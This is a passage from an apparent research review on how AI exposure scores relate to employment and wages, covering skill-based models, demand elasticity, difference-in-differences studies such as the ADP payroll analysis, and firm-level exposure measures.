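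Some objections concern the formula itself. It covers only existing tasks that become cheaper, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific research. The second omission matters more as AI takes on research work. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less accurate if AI changes a large part of the economy. The estimate still shows that large growth effects require many exposed tasks, wide adoption and large cost savings at the same time.

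### Why exposed workers may gain or lose

A productivity gain does not determine who benefits from it. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model how automation affects individual workers' pay. They assume that a worker must do all of an occupation's tasks, including the ones the worker is bad at. In the model, when a machine takes over one task, the worker divides the freed time among the others in proportion to the time each took before.

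In this example, two hypothetical accounting clerks each spend 60 percent of the day reconciling accounts and 40 percent dealing with customers. The table simplifies the model by treating pay as the average value of an hour's work and by ignoring what the software produces.

| | Value of an hour reconciling | Value of an hour with customers | Pay before | Pay after software does the reconciling |
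|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | $30 | $15 | $24 | $15 |
| Clerk B | $20 | $30 | $24 | $30 |

The two clerks have the same job title, exposure score and starting pay, but automation removes the task that A does best and lets B do more of what B does best. In Freund and Mann's model, A would probably leave for another occupation rather than accept the full loss.

To estimate how many workers resemble each clerk, Freund and Mann needed to know people's skills at separate tasks, which no survey records. They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. Then they inferred skills from the careers of people in a long-running American survey. Suppose software engineers only code, while economists code and write. If someone has done both jobs, their coding skill can be inferred from their pay as an engineer,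 and their writing skill from the part of their pay as an economist that coding skill doesn't explain. Having only ever been an economist is also evidence about someone's skills, because a much better coder would probably have chosen engineering.

Freund and Mann then simulated the automation of the information-processing tasks that are most exposed in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. In the simulation, workers who specialize in those tasks leave office and administrative jobs and lose pay. Workers in the same jobs who are better with customers or at coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who enter the occupation because it no longer requires a skill they lack.

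Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises in the simulation largely because different people now hold the jobs. A study that compared only occupational averages could report a gain even if many of the original workers were worse off. Freund and Mann find that this problem is worse for language models than for industrial robots, because people's skills differ more in the tasks that language models affect.

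These results come from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it cannot show what happens if cheaper bookkeeping lowers the fees firms can charge or increases demand for bookkeeping. The model also treats exposed tasks as automated, although Eloundou and colleagues rated only the time saved. The skill estimates come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, whose members were born between 1957 and 1964, and younger workers may have a different mix of skills. The size of the gains and losses depends on these assumptions and data, but the argument that two people with the same exposure score can fare differently does not.

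### The last ten per cent of a job

Whether an exposed occupation shrinks depends heavily on demand, which Freund and Mann leave out. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent, which may expand to fill the day. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) examines this idea in an essay on the last ten percent for the Economic Innovation Group. Lawyers freed from reviewing documents might give better advice to more clients, or there might be less legal work for them to do.

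Arithmetic shows what the optimistic case requires. Suppose a lawyer's case used to take 100 hours and now takes 10. The number of lawyers stays the same only if there are ten times as many cases. If the price of a case falls in proportion to the hours, employment changes by the factor

h^(1 − ε),

where h is the new number of hours per case divided by the old one (here 0.1), and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in cases for each 1 percent fall in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to about 32 percent of its old level. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with 1.5 it triples. The exposure score is identical in all three cases.

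Gans gives another reason why hours per case may fall less than the score implies. In work with Avi Goldfarb that builds on the O-ring model, he argues that people do the remaining tasks better when they can give them more attention, which he calls the focus mechanism. If the lawyer now spends 30 hours on strategy instead of 10 because clients value the better result, the number of cases has to rise only 3.3-fold to keep every lawyer employed. The mechanism works only while some essential task still needs a person. Once AI could credibly do the whole job, the effect on pay would be much harder to predict.

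Firms can also change which tasks make up a job, and a score based on a fixed list of tasks doesn't account for this. If AI reads the scans, one hospital might have its radiologists both advise other doctors and supervise the software. Another might leave the advice to senior doctors and hire specialists to monitor the software. The radiologists' exposure score would be the same at both hospitals, but the hospitals would reward different skills and perhaps employ different numbers of people.

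Some changes would not appear in payroll data. A software engineer who no longer has to do routine debugging may spend the time refining a tool, for the same salary and official hours. AI may also intensify work or lengthen the day, so higher productivity does not necessarily make a job easier.

Gans would therefore turn an exposure score into a forecast by asking which tasks are exposed, what expertise remains, whether freed time improves the other tasks, whether firms will redesign the job, how much demand will grow and what the data leave out. Task lists and time shares help answer the first question and partly answer the second. Answering the rest would require records of how workers spend their time before and after adoption, measures of the quality of the remaining work, job advertisements that show new specialist roles, and workers' reports of how hard they work.

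## Employment and wage studies that use exposure scores

Economists have begun to check whether exposed occupations are losing jobs or pay. Most compare occupations with high and low exposure scores before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The before-and-after design

This comparison is called a difference-in-differences. Researchers measure the change in employment in exposed occupations, subtract the change in less exposed ones, and treat the remainder as the effect of AI. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as population growth. With data on many occupations, they usually estimate a regression:

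ln L(k,t) = a(k) + d(t) + θ × x(k) × After(t) + error.

Here L(k,t) is the number of workers in occupation *k* in month *t*, x(k) is the occupation's exposure score, and After(t) is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. The term a(k) accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and d(t) for changes common to all of them. The coefficient θ is the extra change in employment associated with exposure.

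θ measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before 2022. The groups differ a great deal to begin with. Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of American workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that hurt well-paid graduates after 2022 would therefore look like an effect of AI.

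The design also assumes that AI's effects on one group don't spill over to the other. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each have 100 workers, and five people lose exposed jobs and find unexposed ones. The groups now have 95 and 105 workers, so employment is about 10 percent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, although total employment hasn't changed. The design would also miss an effect that reached every occupation equally, because subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove it.

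Exposure scores should not depend on what later happened to the jobs. For this reason, *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses the index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was released on a single date, but workplaces adopted the technology gradually, so an average over the whole period since the release may understate the latest effect.

### The ADP payroll study

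The most widely discussed results come from the records of ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable or grew.

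"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) sorted occupations into five groups by the beta exposure scores GPT-4 assigned in 2023, then compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month. This comparison removes the effect of a firm cutting all its hiring because it lost orders or faced higher borrowing costs, but not the effect of a shock to one occupation across all firms.

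In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms with continuous records since January 2021. In their new, simpler headline comparison, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

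The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different measures. On the new measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in under a year. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed group has weakened. The first version of the study, in August 2025, estimated a fall of 11.7 log points, which are close to percentage points for changes of this size. With the same rules for selecting firms, the new data give a fall of 5.3 log points, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimated fall for the second most exposed group grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points.

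Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the weaker within-firm result to better matching of ADP's job codes to the exposure scores and to filling in codes that were missing for about 30 percent of the sample. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, they accept that the weaker result raises fair questions about how much of the gap AI caused. The within-firm comparison was the study's best control for shocks to particular employers, so its weakening seems at least as important as the larger headline estimate.

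The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not quit or lose them more often than before. Base pay has hardly diverged by age or exposure. The payroll figures for pay leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that are also the most exposed.

The researchers also used firms with records since 2018 to compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, controlling for other differences between them. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

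| Controls | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work, from job adverts | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work and graduates together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

For the other age groups, the difference without controls was 5 points or less in either direction.

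Only controlling for education changes the result much. If the market for young graduates worsened for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better. But if generative AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. The data can't easily narrow that range because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

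### Automating and augmenting uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's labels for Claude conversations to separate uses that automate a task, where AI takes it over, from uses that augment it, where AI helps with it. In the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks and grew in those where augmenting use was most common.

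The 2026 version includes the automating share, the augmenting share and total Claude use in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation of the automating share is associated with employment growth about 10 points lower, while the other two measures have no significant relationship with growth. Among workers aged 41 to 49, the augmenting share is associated with growth about 2 points higher. Both results also appear with Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026 instead of March 2025.

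Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, which new graduates mostly rely on, and complements what people learn through practice.

The labels describe what Claude's users did, and chat logs have gaps in coverage. Occupations with the lowest augmenting shares hardly appear in the logs, so their low shares mostly reflect little use of Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results after dropping occupations with little use. The logs also date from after ChatGPT's release, so changes in a job could have influenced how people in it used AI.

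### Studies that find little or no effect

According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the whole workforce and found no evidence that large language models are affecting employment or wages in the United States. The Lab cautioned that this finding holds only if researchers can separate the arrival of these models from other shocks.

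The Lab's estimate uses a variant of the before-and-after design called synthetic difference-in-differences. The researcher weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined past trend runs parallel to that of the exposed group, rather than comparing the exposed group with all other occupations. This makes the design's main assumption more plausible, but it can't account for a new shock that hits only the exposed group after 2022. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) used the same method and found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

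Several other studies use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of households. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Bharat Chandar, who also co-wrote the ADP study, found no systematic difference in CPS employment between more and less exposed occupations. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025), Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag got similar findings with five exposure measures from four papers. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, reports that unemployment had risen less among exposed workers than among others.

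Massenkoff and McCrory also used the CPS, but with their own measure of observed exposure. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks rarely appear in Anthropic's records of Claude use. They chose unemployment as their main outcome because falling employment in one occupation may do little harm if people find work in another.

Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but the change is indistinguishable from zero. Meng and Chen (2026) repeated the comparison in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* and estimated the change at 0.21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

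Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point, but it could miss a smaller one. It should therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group would double from 3 to 6 percent.

Massenkoff and McCrory also followed people aged 22 to 25 from month to month to see who started a new job. Throughout the period, about 2 percent a month started one in an unexposed occupation. From 2024, the rate for the most exposed occupations dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young people's rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results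 on 8 March 2026 because the labels of the two groups were swapped, so early copies show the reverse of the finding.

### How much job loss a null result rules out

A near-zero estimate is reassuring only if it is precise. Meng and Chen assessed the precision of the CPS results by calculating the largest job losses consistent with them.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their work hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours as a result, or roughly 0.36 hours saved per hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen call this full conversion and use it as a benchmark.

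| Comparison re-estimated with CPS data | Largest fall the data allow, per 1% of working time | Fall under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| Chandar | 0.45% | 0.35% |

In both cases the data are compatible with employers having cut jobs in proportion to all the hours AI saved, and also with no cuts at all. At the current level of use, converting all of those hours into job cuts would eliminate only about 2 percent of jobs nationally, which is hard to detect in a household survey.

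Meng and Chen's benchmark depends on the strong assumptions that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation and that hours of AI use are proportional to Anthropic's observed exposure, which was not built to measure hours. They also acknowledge that they chose some details, such as which occupations to include, after seeing the results. The 0.39 figure is so close to 0.36 that different choices might have put it below. Their broader point does not depend on the exact figures, because the confidence intervals are wide compared with any effect that AI could plausibly have had so far.

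### Young workers in a national average

The ADP study and the studies of the whole workforce conflict less than their headlines suggest. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they are also about a tenth of the workforce in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to less than 2 percent of employment in those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. At a Hamilton Project event, Chandar described the aggregate effect of AI as "quite small" and the effect on groups such as entry-level workers as more uncertain.

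Results also depend on whether a study measures hiring or unemployment. Young people who fail to get a first job have no previous occupation to report, so the CPS cannot count them as unemployed accountants or programmers. They may also stay in education or take other work. Hiring of young people can therefore slow while unemployment in exposed occupations stays flat, and Massenkoff and McCrory found both.

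Differences between samples are harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind that in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau survey, the gap was 2.2 points and not significantly different from zero.

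The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, the ADP data show a gap of 7 points, while in the national survey exposed jobs grew 25 points faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the Census Bureau had revised the survey's population weights for 2024. Without weights, the national gap widens to 4.7 points, still about a third of ADP's. ADP's customers tend to be larger firms, and some of the young people they did not hire may have found similar work elsewhere. The 19 percent figure is therefore good evidence about those firms but probably too high for the country.

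### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Several economists argue that the job market for exposed occupations was weakening before ChatGPT's release. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began earlier in 2022, when interest rates were rising. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reaches a similar conclusion. Brookings adds that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and that executives would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to overhiring.

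Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that interest rates explain little, because occupations sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and because the gap kept widening after rates peaked. They concede that their measure of rate sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Equitable Growth notes that in February 2026 they also accepted that general economic conditions probably explain the declines before 2024.

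They also accept that the trends before ChatGPT were not parallel. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, because people in office jobs could keep working through the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. They estimate that the first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. If employment had only been returning to normal, the fall would have stopped in late 2022, when the boom had unwound.

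This argument counts against the pandemic explanation, but it does not rule out a longer decline in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen looked for one in the government's annual employment estimates for 686 occupations, which cover workers of all ages. From May 2022 to May 2025, employment grew 2.7 percent less in occupations with one standard deviation more observed exposure. From 2016 to 2019, before generative AI could have had any effect, it grew 1.6 percent less, though that estimate is not quite significant. When they compared only occupations within the same broad group, the 2022 to 2025 difference shrank to 0.7 percent and was also not significant.

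Exposed young workers may also do badly whenever hiring slows. Meng and Chen report that in earlier work they found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Most new hires in jobs that require a degree are 22 or older, so a hiring freeze quickly affects that age group's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree.

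Independent evidence from the Census Bureau supports part of each side's case. Using government records on employers, Lee Tucker found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12.4 percent in relative terms in exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy. The records cover more than ADP's customers, but they list each worker's industry and not their occupation, so the study cannot separate a bank's programmers from its cashiers.

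A second dispute concerns remote work, which may make firms reluctant to hire juniors who need supervision. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the relationship between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP data, the relationship grew stronger. For each standard deviation of AI exposure, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.06 percentage points between 2019 and 2025, and by 1.52 points after accounting for remote work. Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and job adverts and define junior roles by seniority, while the ADP version uses age. The result evidently depends on the data, and neither side has shown that its source is better for this question.

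### Errors in the exposure scores

If a score contains random errors, some less exposed occupations end up in the exposed group and the reverse, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. In a simple regression, the estimated effect shrinks to

estimated effect = true effect × var(true scores) / (var(true scores) + var(errors)).

The last term is the score's reliability, which was about 0.75 for a single model's ranking in the British comparison of nine models. If the 2023 scores were no more reliable, a true gap of 20 percent would appear as 15 percent. Random error would then be a reason to think effects are larger than the studies report.

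Meng and Chen caution that this holds only if the errors are unrelated to true exposure and to other influences on employment, and nobody has established either condition. If raters overestimated exposure in office jobs that firms had overfilled during the pandemic, the drop in employment there after 2022 would look like an effect of AI, and the rating error would make the estimate too large.

Repeating an analysis with different exposure scores can show whether the result depends on the choice of score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, including a version of the Felten index for language models and Microsoft's applicability score. With each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also used five measures and found little or no effect with any of them. The choice of score therefore probably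 isn't the main reason the two studies disagree. Differences in age groups and data sources seem more important.

These tests are limited because most of the measures rank desk work near the top and may share the same mistakes. Using a different model to rate the tasks has changed results in other studies, such as the British one on job adverts. Differences between indices could also have a large effect on a national average. *Practice Makes Perfect* notes that the Felten index and a second measure disagree most about a few fields, including education. Classing teachers as highly exposed would let growth in schools offset losses in software, while classing them as less exposed would add that growth to the comparison group.

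### Exposure inside the firm

An occupational score treats an accountant at a bank and one at a supermarket chain as equally exposed, whatever their employers do with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) built a measure for 2010 to 2023 that varies by firm, occupation and year. They used 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts linked to publicly traded American companies.

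1. They searched the profiles for employees who develop or adapt AI for their firm, and found about 500,000 such positions.
2. A language model extracted about a million descriptions of what the AI was for, such as forecasting fraud in car loans at JPMorgan Chase.
3. They compared each description with about 20,000 O\*NET tasks, using embeddings, and counted a task as exposed to an application if the pair was among the most similar 5 percent.
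4. They calculated each task's exposure in a firm and year as

exposure = share of the firm's AI applications that match the task × ln(1 + number of the firm's AI applications).

At JPMorgan Chase, AI for fraud detection and forecasting matched tasks done by accountants and other financial specialists. At Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains matched the work of purchasing managers and buyers.

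Hampole and colleagues then checked whether AI was replacing these tasks. When a task's exposure in a firm rose by one standard deviation, the firm's job adverts became 2 percent less likely to ask for the related skills. This is evidence that the scores track real changes in the skills firms look for, and few occupational indices have such evidence behind them.

Hampole and colleagues separate the average exposure of a job's tasks from how concentrated that exposure is. Suppose two jobs each have five equally long tasks and an average exposure of 0.2. In the first job, every task scores 0.2. In the second, one task scores 1 and the rest score 0, so the worker can hand that task to AI and spend the time on the other four. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while a one-standard-deviation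 rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 percent.

Firms don't adopt AI at random, so a simple comparison could confuse the effects of AI with those of already growing fast. To avoid this, the researchers used the universities from which each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities later produced many graduates with AI skills, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons that had little to do with its own prospects. Adoption predicted in this way still led to faster growth in sales, profits and employment.

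Within firms, employment in the highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. Firm growth offset this decline, because these occupations are more common in firms that adopt AI and grow, and their share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. The share of food preparation workers also fell, although few of their tasks are exposed to AI, because their employers rarely adopt it and grow more slowly. A before-and-after study that used them as an unaffected comparison group would miss this decline.

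The measure ends in 2023, so it mostly covers older systems for prediction and pattern recognition. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but their method would be harder to apply there. Their data already omit AI bought from outside the firm, and a firm can buy chatbot subscriptions without employing anyone to build the software.

Studies of firms that adopt generative AI are an important complement to exposure scores. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that adoption was not the main driver of the decline in early-career employment, and Meng and Chen add that the decline was no more concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI than in others. ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which employers had adopted generative AI. They compared states instead and found that employment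 of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, more than in other states.

The Danish evidence is closer to a direct test because it covers workplaces rather than whole states. States with heavy use of Claude may simply have large technology industries. The Danish evidence could still miss some effects of AI, because a firm that stops hiring juniors in the expectation that AI will soon do their work, or because competitors with AI have taken its customers, would count as not having adopted AI.
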